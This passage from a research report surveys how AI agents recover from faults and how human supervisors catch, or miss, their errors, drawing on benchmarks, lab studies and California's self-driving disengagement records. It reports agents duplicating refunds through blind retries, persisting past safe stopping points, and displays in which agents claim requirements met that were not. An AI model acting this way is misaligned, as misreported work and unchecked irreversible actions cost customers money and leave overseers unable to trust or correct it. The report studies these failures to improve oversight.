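| Report truthfully | Share of failures that the agent reports accurately | Three of three |

The remaining damage of $3,960 depends on all the steps before the report and on how many of the agent's actions anyone can undo. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of recovery in business software, classifies the effects of tools as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. Cancelling a pending payment reverses it. Once the bank has sent the money, the retailer can only compensate, for example by asking the customer to return it. An email that the customer has read is irreversible. A retailer can work out what share of the agent's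 actions falls into each class before anything goes wrong, although the shares change with time because a pending payment soon becomes final.

Several research groups have studied single steps of recovery. For diagnosis, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built AgentErrorBench, a set of failed runs labelled by cause: memory, reflection, planning, action or the surrounding system. Their paper, *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They can Learn From Failures*, also presents a debugging tool that looks for the original error and gives the agent a correction. It scored 24% higher than the strongest alternative on fully correct diagnoses. *DeployBench* (2026), a test of installing research software, labels what an agent does after each failed command as inspecting logs and files, adapting the command before retrying, or looping, which means repeating itself without meaningful change. Frequent looping suggests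 that the agent hasn't found the cause of the failure.

*ContinuityBench* interrupts agents partway through a task and has them continue from the same point. Average success falls from 41.7% to 28.0%. In 11 of 18 comparisons, agents did better when given only a summary of the earlier work than when also given a full list of actions.

### Availability and repair time

Reliability engineers often combine failure and repair in one number, availability, which is the share of time that a system works:

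Availability = average working time between failures / (average working time between failures + average repair time)

A system that runs for 99 hours and then needs a 1-hour repair has an availability of 99%, and so does one that runs for 9.9 hours and then needs a 6-minute repair. Both are down for 10 hours in every 1,000, but the first fails 10 times in that period and the second fails 100 times. If each failure sends out an unrecoverable $500 payment, the first system loses $5,000 and the second loses $50,000. Faster repairs don't reduce these losses, because the money is gone before the repair begins.

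Measured availability also depends on when downtime starts counting. Suppose an agent works correctly for 99 hours, makes wrong payments for 10 hours before anyone notices, and then takes an hour to repair. It worked correctly for 99 of 110 hours, or 90%, but a log that counts downtime only from detection would record 109 of 110 hours, or 99%.

### Accuracy with and without faults

The simplest score for a fault-injection test compares accuracy with and without the faults. Rabanser and colleagues use this ratio, capped at 1:

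Fault robustness = min(accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults, 1)

An agent that solves 80% of tasks normally and 60% under faults scores 0.75, the ratio of the two rates. Capping the score at 1 biases it slightly downward when faults barely change accuracy, because the cap lowers chance results above 1 but leaves those below 1 unchanged.

A bigger problem is that a weak agent can score higher than a strong one. Suppose 20% of the tasks in a test need two tool calls and 80% need ten, each call has a 5% chance of a fault, and neither agent can recover from faults. The weak agent can solve only the two-call tasks, and it completes both calls without a fault 0.95² ≈ 90% of the time. The strong agent can solve every task, but it completes ten calls without a fault only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time.

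| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without faults | 20% | 100% |
| Accuracy with faults | 18% | 66% |
| Fault robustness | 0.90 | 0.66 |

The two agents are equally bad at recovery. The weak one scores higher because it fails the long tasks even without faults, so injecting faults causes few additional failures.

Sah and colleagues run every task twice from the same starting conditions, once with a fault and once without. They take the pairs in which the agent succeeded without the fault, and their conditional recovery rate is the share of these in which it also succeeded with the fault. This excludes tasks that the agent couldn't do even without the fault, but the two agents in the example would still score 90% and 66%, because the strong agent's tasks are longer. A fair comparison uses only the tasks that both agents can do. Both score 90% on the two-call tasks.

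### Faults from outside the agent

Agents often recover from faults that produce a clear error message and have changed nothing. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) injected timeouts, rate limits, incomplete data and changed data formats into 20 tasks such as booking a flight or returning a product. A simple agent that alternates reasoning with actions recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%). A more complex agent that also reflects on its failures recovered from 35 of 52 (67%) and used more extra calls. The samples are so small that this difference could easily be chance. The models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are also now old.

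Faults still lower the success rates of newer agents. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on ten sets of customer-service and tool-use tasks. Tool failures reduced success rates in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by as much as 46.7 percentage points.

A timeout is most dangerous when the action has already worked. Suppose the payment service pays a refund, but the network loses the confirmation. The agent sees the same error as if the refund had failed, and if it retries, the customer gets the money twice.

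Sah and colleagues tested this fault in 2,880 pairs of runs on 12 business workflows. Two small Llama models succeeded in 83.5% of the runs without the fault, but their conditional recovery rate was 46.7%. When the software simply retried failed calls, 53.3% of the runs with the fault duplicated an action. Larger commercial models did no better. With simple retries, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 completed about 80% of the tasks without the fault and recovered in 21% and 22% of those tasks, respectively.

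The timing of the fault made a large difference to recovery. The next table gives the commercial models' conditional recovery rates on the four workflows that allowed a fault at each of the three points.

| When the fault occurs | Simple retry | Checking before retrying |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action changes anything | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the confirmation | 43% | 75% |

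Checking helps when the agent can find out whether the action worked. It helps much less when the change is half finished, because the agent also needs a tool to repair it. In one workflow, an interrupted operation left a lock file that blocked every later attempt.

Servers can help agents recover from lost confirmations by supporting idempotency keys, which are labels on requests that let a server recognise a repeat and ignore it. Across the 12 workflows, the same commercial models recovered in 33% of cases when only some servers supported these keys and in 97% when every server did. A recovery rate therefore depends on both the agent and the services it uses. The retailer might gain more by changing its payment provider than its model.

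Advice to the agent is a less dependable remedy. *AgentFaultBench* (Sachin Gupta, 2026) injected tool errors into an isolated copy of GitLab, a service for managing software projects. In three comparisons drawn from 1,944 planned runs, recovery advice changed the success rate by −8.3, 0 and +1.1 percentage points relative to a neutral reminder, though the last two were inconclusive because some results were missing. Revised guidance did better in a later study, with 161 correct results in 192 planned runs, compared with 142 for neutral feedback.

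### Recovery from the agent's own mistakes

When an agent makes the mistake itself, there may be no error message. For example, if it issues a $4,000 refund instead of a $40 one, the payment service processes the refund normally, so the agent has to notice the mistake before it can repair it.

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia et al., 2026) studied 1,403 such errors in 1,259 recorded runs of office and web tasks. Two language models marked where each error began and ended, and three researchers checked every mark. Agents recovered without help from 55% of the errors in office and other computer tasks and 33% of those in the separate set of web tasks. On computer tasks where all three tested models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 44% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 53% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64%.

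Most recoveries were quick, with a median of two steps on the computer tasks and three on the web tasks, although the slowest took 78. These times cover only the errors that agents repaired, which excludes two-thirds of the errors on the web tasks. An average repair time calculated this way can make an agent look better at recovery than it is if it fixes easy mistakes and leaves the hard ones.

Repairing only some of the errors in a task did little to help agents complete it. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they repaired every error, 18.0% of those in which they repaired some, and 20.6% of those in which they repaired none. Task difficulty may explain part of this pattern, since a task that causes several errors may also be harder to finish. Even so, an agent that repairs three out of four errors has a recovery rate of 75% but may still deliver a wrong result.

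A supervisor who sees an error has to decide whether to step in or wait. Duan and colleagues trained a program to predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would recover. It identified 59% to 75% of the errors that agents failed to repair, depending on the model. They did not test whether stepping in would have helped.

Another test starts an agent from a different model's failed attempt. For *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), Letta, a company that sells memory software for agents, had a weak model attempt tasks in a computer terminal. When it failed, Letta gave other models the altered files and the record of what the weak model had done. Five models averaged 26.3% on the original tasks and 11.2% when starting from the failed attempts. Some of that drop may come from selection, because the tasks the weak model failed are probably harder than average.

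The change in ranking is harder to explain by selection alone. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest on the original tasks, at 34.8%, but came third in recovery, while GPT-5 came first in recovery despite scoring only 20.2% on the original tasks. Models did worst when they saw the full record of failed actions and best when they saw only the altered files. This fits ContinuityBench's result that a summary can be more useful than a complete history. Letta sells tools for managing what an agent remembers, so it has a commercial interest in this finding.

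Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, reran 12 of Recovery-Bench's failed states with three newer models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. From each state, each model took each of three actions eight times: retrying the task, verifying the current result, and handing over to a replacement agent. When the researchers chose the action that did best in one trial and tested it on fresh runs, it succeeded between 1.4% and 8.3% of the time. Failed repairs don't fully explain these low rates, because in 487 of the 864 runs the model broke the test's required format and the checking software never judged its work.

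Xu and colleagues also show that a recovery test can give consistent results even when no recovery action works. For one model, independent trials agreed on the best action 85% of the time, but only because every action failed and so all of them tied for first.

### Mistakes that change something

A needless search wastes a few seconds, but cancelling the wrong booking leaves something to repair. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares these two kinds of action on τ-bench's shop and airline tasks. It counts how many more or fewer state-changing actions, such as cancellations and refunds, each run had than a correct run, and does the same for read-only actions.

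Each extra or missing state-changing action reduced the odds of success by 55% to 96%, depending on the model and the domain. For actions that only read state, the reduction was at most 19%. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so a 96% reduction would lower an agent's chance of success from 90% (odds of 9 to 1) to about 26% (odds of 0.36 to 1).

This result is partly due to τ-bench scoring tasks by the final state of the database, since an unwanted refund is likely to fail the task and an unnecessary search can't alter the database. The result still suggests putting safeguards on the steps that change something. Only 14–18% of the agents' steps did, so Cuadron and colleagues had the agent ask for confirmation before each of them, which interrupts the user in about one turn in six. Together with reminders of the rules and a shorter working history, this raised one model's airline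 score by 28% relative to its starting level, and Claude's by 9%. However, a simulated user gave the confirmations, and a busy supervisor might approve a mistake without reading the request.

A different benchmark also named *SABER* (2026) evaluates coding agents by their actions and the state in which they leave a project. This can reveal damage that checking the final answer would miss.

### When stopping is the right result

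When a fault has no safe repair, the agent should stop and ask. Most recovery tests score whether the agent completed the task, so they count a correct stop as a failure. Sah and colleagues point out that a test that scores only final answers can pass an agent that duplicated an action and fail one that halted safely. Their own test detects duplicated actions, but its main recovery rate still requires the agent to complete the task.

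Suppose the payment service is unreliable during 100 refunds. A cautious agent stops each time and passes the request to an employee, at a cost of $10 per request. A persistent agent keeps trying, and it completes 30 refunds, pays another 20 customers twice at a cost of $200 each, and leaves the remaining 50 requests for the employee. The persistent agent has a higher completion rate, 30% against 0%, but it costs the retailer $4,500 rather than $1,000. A developer who trains or selects agents by completion rate would therefore favour the more expensive agent.

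One remedy, favoured by Pan and colleagues, is to score a safe stop as a success. This rule would give a perfect score to an agent that always stops if applied carelessly, so testers need cases where stopping is right and cases where it is wrong. Liu and colleagues provide both in paired tasks, and they check whether the agent actually refrained from acting or only said it would. Chen and colleagues control whether each fault can be overcome by retrying, by switching to an equivalent tool, or not at all, so the tester knows in advance whether the agent should carry on.

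*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) distinguishes two errors that coding agents make. Over-persistence is continuing after the agent has enough evidence that a barrier will remain. Premature handoff is stopping before it has that evidence, or abandoning a fault it could have repaired. The paper's experiments compare agents with and without an explicit way to escalate, because an agent that can't ask for help may have little choice but to try again.

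*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that some benchmarks measure whether agents stop in time and others measure whether they cause effects outside their task, but no study measures both. An evaluator could fill this gap by reporting completed tasks, safe stops, needless stops and harmful actions together.

Stopping is safe only if it leaves things in a safe state. If an agent closes a customer's ticket but halts before issuing the refund, the customer goes unpaid and nobody is looking for the problem. A driverless car that stops in a traffic lane can strand its passengers and block other vehicles, and a person who has to take over may be slow to do so.

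### From test recovery to recovery in service

All these experiments used test environments or recorded test runs, so they can't show whether agents that recover well there also recover well in real use. Sah and colleagues say that a high score on their benchmark doesn't guarantee that an agent is safe to leave unmonitored. They inject only one fault per run, whereas a real outage can make several services fail together, and their payment and cloud services are simulated.

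Even if an agent behaved the same in service as in the tests, its recovery rate would depend on which faults it met. With simple retries, the two commercial models recovered in 78% of cases across the 12 workflows when the fault came before the action took effect, and in 21% when it came afterwards. The overall rate would be about 73% if 90% of the retailer's timeouts came before the payment, but about 50% if only half did. The retailer could estimate this share from its logs if they record whether each timed-out payment went through.

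Its logs would help less with mistaken bulk refunds. Those payments produce no timeout or error message, so a test that injects only failed calls would not show whether the agent could notice and reverse them. A tester would have to plant the mistake, for example by starting the agent just after a $4,000 refund that should have been $40, and then check both the account and what the agent tells the supervisor.

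## Laboratory experiments with human supervisors

A test of the agent alone can show how often it pays the wrong refund, but not whether the supervisor would notice. To find out, researchers ask people to check a system's work that contains errors the researchers already know about. They can then count the errors that people miss, which an intervention log leaves out. They can also show every participant the same outputs, so that any difference in the results comes from the people or the display, not the agent.

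### Measuring trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. The most cited questionnaire is a scale that Jian and colleagues published in 2000, according to *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023). Respondents rate 12 statements about a particular system, such as "The system is reliable" and "The system is deceptive", from 1 to 7. Patton also cites a review that found more than 30 measures of trust, some based on eye movements, heart rate or behaviour.

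Reliance is what people do, so researchers measure it by comparing people's decisions with the system's output. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) use two simple measures alongside reported trust. The agreement rate is how often a person's final decision matches the system's advice. The switch rate is how often people drop their own first answer in favour of that advice. Neither measure depends on whether the advice was right, so researchers also calculate:

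Over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

Under-reliance = correct outputs rejected / all correct outputs

Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 refunds right and the supervisor approves 80. If she approves exactly the correct ones, over-reliance and under-reliance are both zero. If she approves all 20 wrong refunds and 60 of the correct ones, over-reliance is 100% and under-reliance is 25%. The agreement rate is 80% in both cases. Over-reliance equals 1 − *d* and under-reliance equals *a*, so measuring them gives the two unknowns in the intervention-rate formula.

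### How well stated trust predicts reliance

People's trust ratings are a poor guide to how much they depend on a system. Patton collected 25 published correlations between the two and found an average of .15, so trust ratings accounted for about 2% of the variation in dependence. The correlations ranged from −.23 to .71, and the highest came from a study of six people.

Trust was more closely related to monitoring. People who trusted a system more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −.31, but that average comes from three correlations from samples of 35 and six people.

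*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), a later version of the review, also covers experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. A retailer that surveys its supervisors after an upgrade could therefore find a large rise in trust even if they had barely changed how they work.

Questionnaires about a person's general attitude to automation may be more useful. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes an experiment in which 40 students filled in a 20-item scale of "complacency potential" and then monitored an automated system for failures. Those who scored above the median did worse at monitoring. This was one small group of students, but the scale was at least related to monitoring performance, the outcome that matters to a retailer.

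### Steady automation and missed failures

Complacency, in this research, means monitoring a system too little because it seems to be working. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, suspected that unchanging automation would encourage it. They had 24 adults use a simple flight simulator. The participants kept a marker on target and managed the fuel by hand, while software monitored four gauges and corrected faults. Each ten-minute block had 16 faults, and the participants had to catch any the software missed.

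For one group, the software's reliability never changed. It caught 87.5% of the faults for half of these people and 56.25% for the other half. For the second group, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes.

The groups did about equally well in the first ten minutes. In every later block, the people with varying automation caught significantly more of the faults the software missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with constant automation stayed low. Within the constant group, whether the software caught 87.5% or 56.25% of the faults made no significant difference. When the software stopped working for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did not catch up.

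The result depended on people having other work to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) report that when monitoring was the only task, people detected faults very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied. A supervisor who checks refunds between phone calls more closely resembles the participants who also had to steer and manage fuel. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* finds complacency in experts as well as novices, and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it.

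The software in this experiment had constant reliability, meaning that it missed the same number of faults in each block, but participants couldn't predict which ones. This differs slightly from behavioural consistency. An agent that always fails on bulk orders is more predictable, though a supervisor who doesn't know about this weakness sees only a long run of correct refunds.

How much work people hand over also matters. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. The degree was higher if the automation took over a later stage of the work, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information, or if it left people less to do within a stage. The analysts ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1.

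| | All experiments with data | Experiments in which automation began to select actions |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of automation and performance while it works | .51 | .68 |
| Degree of automation and performance after it breaks down | −.34 | −.90 |

More automation therefore helped while it worked but hurt when people had to take over. The harm was greatest where the automation also decided what to do, as a refund agent does. Only nine experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the −.90 comes from a subset of six experiments, some of which did not measure it. The correlations also show only the direction of an effect, not its size. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss this meta-analysis, doubt that experimental data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system.

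If a supervisor relaxes as an agent improves, an update can make the outcome worse. Suppose an agent fails in 10% of tasks and its supervisor catches 80% of the failures, so 2% of tasks have an uncaught failure. An update cuts the failure rate to 4%, but after months of smooth work the supervisor catches only 30% of failures, and uncaught failures rise to 2.8% of tasks. Not counting needless interventions, the intervention rate falls from 8% to 1.2%, which looks like a large improvement. With the supervisor catching only 30%, the update would have to bring the failure rate below about 2.9% to reduce uncaught failures.

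### Programmers who check an agent's code

These older experiments used gauges and alarms, where a fault is visible to anyone who looks, but an agent's faulty work can look finished and correct. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice such faults. Thirty-six participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, where it passed the check but broke one of the requirements. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

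Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the planted code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example would not reveal this defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people made at least one check beyond the compulsory one, so few failed because they did nothing. The 43 defects that remained fall into the following categories.

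| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different fault | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

A log of review activity would therefore have overstated how carefully people checked. It could also understate their care. When people fixed the defect, they spent 62% of the time not typing, possibly because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% when they missed it. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish the cases with fixed defects from those with missed ones.

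Participants' confidence was no better a guide. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of their thoroughness were somewhat more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Among 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, the average thoroughness rating was 0.93 points higher for the defect they caught.

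The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose with programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Beginners may gain the most from an agent that writes code for them, but they were the least able to check that code.

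Participants took longer when they checked carefully, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes went on the repair itself, so checking alone added less than that. Even so, five more minutes on each of 1,000 refunds would add 83 hours, a third of the time employees took to do all the refunds themselves.

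Developers have similar habits in everyday work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that they oversee agents by setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. When code is hard to review, some treat passing tests as a guarantee that it is correct, even though code with a silent defect can still pass.

### What the supervisor sees and approves

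A better display might make errors easier to find. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. The agent shows its plan, screenshots and a description of each action, and asks for approval before irreversible actions. The 12 participants in a first study found this record long and repetitive. They ended up with the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to compare the cost of annual and daily tickets for an aquarium. One participant believed a log entry that listed three items as added to a food order, but the cart held only two.

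The researchers then tried three kinds of summary with another 12 people. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

For the final study, the researchers built a new display organized around the list of requirements, with links to the evidence for each. A green tick marked any requirement that the agent claimed to have met, whether or not it had. Twelve new participants each judged four results with the old display and four with the new one. The results came from real runs, and half were wrong.

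| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong results caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct results rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per result | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when a wrong result was caught | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when a wrong result was missed (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the table are calculated from the published averages. People missed 11 of the 24 wrong results with either display, so the small rise in accuracy did not come from catching more errors. With the new display, they caught errors faster but were more confident when they missed one, though with so few cases the confidence interval for that effect only just excludes zero. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks raised people's confidence. One participant said the agent seemed "100% confident"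 because of the tick. Displaying an agent's confidence can therefore do harm if the confidence is wrong, and current agents are often confident about work that has failed.

Another design has people approve a plan before the agent acts. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people supervised agents on six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The agents worked well when the plan was good and people took part in carrying it out. But people easily misjudged an agent whose plan merely seemed plausible. When approving a plan, people also can't catch errors that arise later, such as the agent misreading the quantity on a bulk order.

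Designers can instead ask people to commit to their own answer before they see the system's. Spillner and colleagues found no evidence that this reduced over-reliance. It would also take a lot of a refund supervisor's time, because she would have to work out each refund herself.

Frequent requests for approval can also lead to "approval fatigue", which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Choosing the right work to review may save more effort than improving the approval screen. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Over 1,000 tasks, that is a difference of 96 reviews, or about six hours at the pace of Grunde-McLaughlin's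 participants.

### After people see an error

Dissanayake and colleagues found some sign that supervisors became more careful after a visible mistake, but the effect didn't last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task that had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, and the researchers call the result suggestive. It agrees with what people told them in interviews about ordinary use, where one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

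Other experiments found little change in behaviour even straight after a failure. Gawron describes a study by Riley in which students could hand a simple sorting task to an automated system. The share who used it did not fall after it failed. When Riley repeated the experiment with pilots, a third kept using the automation the whole time it was failing.

*Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a synthesis of studies on AI advice, finds that when people report less trust, their reliance does not consistently fall by a similar amount. It also notes that few studies measured reliance after the system's performance got worse.

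Trust can also recover after an error. Researchers call this trust repair when someone brings it about on purpose, for example with an apology or an explanation, but it may also happen without such effort. In the dissertation *The dynamics of trust and reliance in human AI interactions*, participants became more tolerant of a system's errors as they grew familiar with it, and this tolerance was not always appropriate. If the cause of the five bulk refunds is still there, a supervisor whose trust has recovered is less likely to catch the sixth. To find out whether an incident has made its supervisors more careful, a company should therefore look at how they check the system's work rather than survey them.

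### From the laboratory to a refund queue

Participants in these experiments encountered errors far more often than a refund supervisor would. Half of the results in Grunde-McLaughlin's final study were wrong, and the agent's code was wrong in two-thirds of Dissanayake's tasks. The refund agent makes an expensive mistake in one request out of 200, so at 5.8 minutes per task, a participant would need more than 19 hours on average to encounter one. Experiments usually last an hour or two, so researchers plant errors often, which probably keeps people more alert than they would be at work.

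Participants may also work out that they are being tested. Halfway through Dissanayake's experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks about as often as before, but the checks were better targeted. One participant said the results made him suspect a trap. Practice could explain part of the gain. Supervisors whose missed errors are never discovered would not get this feedback.

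Low stakes probably have the opposite effect. Another participant said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that he would check more if the outcome were serious. A supervisor who could lose her job over a $4,000 refund may read more closely than a volunteer doing a practice exercise. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger, and their detection rates are rough because the samples were only 12 or 36 people.

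These experiments do show that an intervention rate can change when the agent hasn't. If we count each rejected result in Grunde-McLaughlin's final study as an intervention, the rate was 15 in 48 with the old display and 13 in 48 with the new one. With both displays, half of the results were wrong and people missed 11 of the wrong ones. A company that redesigned its approval screen could easily mistake a drop like this for an improvement in its agent.

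A company also cannot use a detection rate from an experiment to correct its own log. In Dissanayake's study, the share of silent defects that people fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the programming task. With that range, even if every intervention were needed, an intervention rate of 4% could correspond to a failure rate anywhere from about 5% to 50%.

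## Road records of self-driving cars

Laboratory experiments can show how many errors supervisors miss, but not whether a measure predicts harm once a system is in use. Self-driving cars offer the longest public record for checking that. From 2014, California required companies testing these cars to report how often people took over from them and, separately, to report crashes. In April 2026 the state dropped the takeover requirement but kept the crash requirement.

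### How California counted disengagements

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued its first rules for testing self-driving cars in 2014. A test driver sat behind the wheel, watched the car and took over when necessary, which made the driver a supervisor like the employee who watches the refund agent. Each year, every company reported its miles in autonomous mode, its disengagements and their causes.

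The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the old definition of a disengagement. It was a deactivation of autonomous mode because a failure in the technology was detected or because safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control. For a car without a driver, it was a deactivation required for the safety of the occupants or the public. Taking over to park for lunch did not count as a disengagement.

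The last reports cover December 2024 to November 2025. Companies drove more than 9 million test miles in that year, 4.192 million of them with no driver in the car, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). The DMV also warned that it had not designed the reports to compare companies.

*Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, compares disengagements at two companies. Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, had 124 in 635,868 miles, or one every 5,128 miles. Delphi, a parts maker, had 178 in 3,125 miles, or one every 18 miles. The gap is so wide that Waymo's technology was probably ahead, but the figures don't show how much of the gap came from different roads and reporting habits.

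The reports also left out commercial service, where the risk to the public was growing, because companies with a permit for that service did not have to report disengagements in it. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers, and none of its commercial trips were counted.

### Why the DMV dropped the reports

When the California DMV revised its rules, the companies collectively opposed any expansion of disengagement reporting. They argued that drivers often disengage for discretionary or routine reasons and that other measures are more closely linked to safety. The DMV accepted this, and its *Final Statement of Reasons* concludes that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

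The DMV now describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, but the rule's definition was narrower, as the lunch example shows. If the reports were full of routine handovers, companies were reporting more than the rule required, or they disagreed about what it meant. In the DMV-funded study *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) blame the wording, which they consider too imprecise to produce uniform and complete reports. A more precise definition might have fixed part of the problem.

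The companies had an obvious interest in ending the public count of their cars' problems, but independent researchers had criticized the count for years.

### Disengagements and crashes

The earliest studies mostly found that incidents increase with miles driven. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, found a high correlation between a company's autonomous miles and its accidents. This correlation is a reason to divide accidents by miles, but it can't show whether cars with more disengagements per mile also crash more per mile. The study also found that test drivers took control an average of 0.83 seconds after a disengagement.

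Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2018), in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles*, studied 144 vehicles that drove 1,116,605 autonomous miles, with 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents. That is one disengagement every 210 miles and one accident for every 127 disengagements. Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021) review this research in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* and cite Banerjee and colleagues' findings that 23% of the accidents involved a disengagement and 0.8% of disengagements led to an accident.

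The two percentages are inconsistent. Dividing all 42 accidents by all 5,328 disengagements gives 0.8%, but this assumes that every accident followed a disengagement. If only 23% of the accidents did, about ten disengagements led to an accident, or 0.2% of the total.

Song and colleagues also cite *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements* (Favarò, Eurich and Nader, 2018), which found that one disengagement in 178 led to a crash. According to *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed of an Automated Shuttle*, Boggs and colleagues (2020) had a much larger sample of 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes. That is one crash for every 1,289 disengagements, about a tenth of the ratio in Banerjee's data. A change in which companies were testing, or in what they chose to report, is a likelier explanation than that disengagements became ten times less dangerous in so short a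 time.

Studies also disagree about who starts a disengagement. People started 25% of those in Boggs and colleagues' sample and about half of Waymo's between 2014 and 2016. *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving*, by the vehicle inspection company DEKRA, puts the share above 80% and attributes it to drivers who felt uncomfortable or took over as a precaution. Depending on the study, an evaluator who removed precautionary takeovers from a count would discard anything from a small part of it to most of it.

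The reports were more useful to engineers looking for the causes of disengagements, which a developer can act on even if the total number is a poor guide to safety. Boggs and colleagues traced 89% of disengagements to the system: 35% to planning, 26% to hardware and software, 21% to perception and 7% to control. U.S. DOT's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) uses the California reports to build a first classification of causes.

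### The claim that 68% of disengagements averted a collision

One published figure appears to contradict this. Chen and Shladover cite Song and colleagues for the finding that 68% of disengagements occurred in situations that would otherwise have led to an imminent collision. If that were true, a disengagement count would nearly be a count of near misses, and California would have discarded valuable evidence.

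Song and colleagues read 168 reports of crashes between 2015 and 2019 in which the car had been driving itself, and listed the events in each in order. A disengagement appears in 41 of the reports. In 28 of those (68%), the next event was the collision. In the other 13, something else happened in between, such as a lane change.

The researchers looked only at crashes, so all 41 disengagements ended in one. The 68% therefore describes how soon the collision followed and can't be used to estimate how many disengagements prevent a collision. Song and colleagues point out that none of these 41 did. Using the 68% to estimate prevention would be like a retailer looking only at bulk refunds that went wrong, finding that the supervisor had opened most of the files just before payment, and concluding that opening a file usually prevents an overpayment.

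The driver took over as a precaution in 19 of those 41 disengagements and in reaction to a reckless road user nearby in 16. Three followed an unwanted movement by the car, two were planned and one was the driver's error. None came from a fault in perception, hardware or software, although system faults account for 89% of disengagements in general. The disengagements that companies recorded before crashes therefore had different causes from most of those in the reports. The comparison is rough because the two studies sorted causes differently and the companies wrote the reports themselves.

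An automated system can also cause a crash by switching off. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its automated system shutting down. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, the software had misclassified a tiny rounding error as an error in the car's location. The DMV later let Pony.ai resume testing, but only with a safety driver.

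### Why a falling disengagement rate can mislead

Developers can still ask whether their own rate is improving, which avoids comparisons between companies. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) advise against drawing conclusions about safety from this trend.

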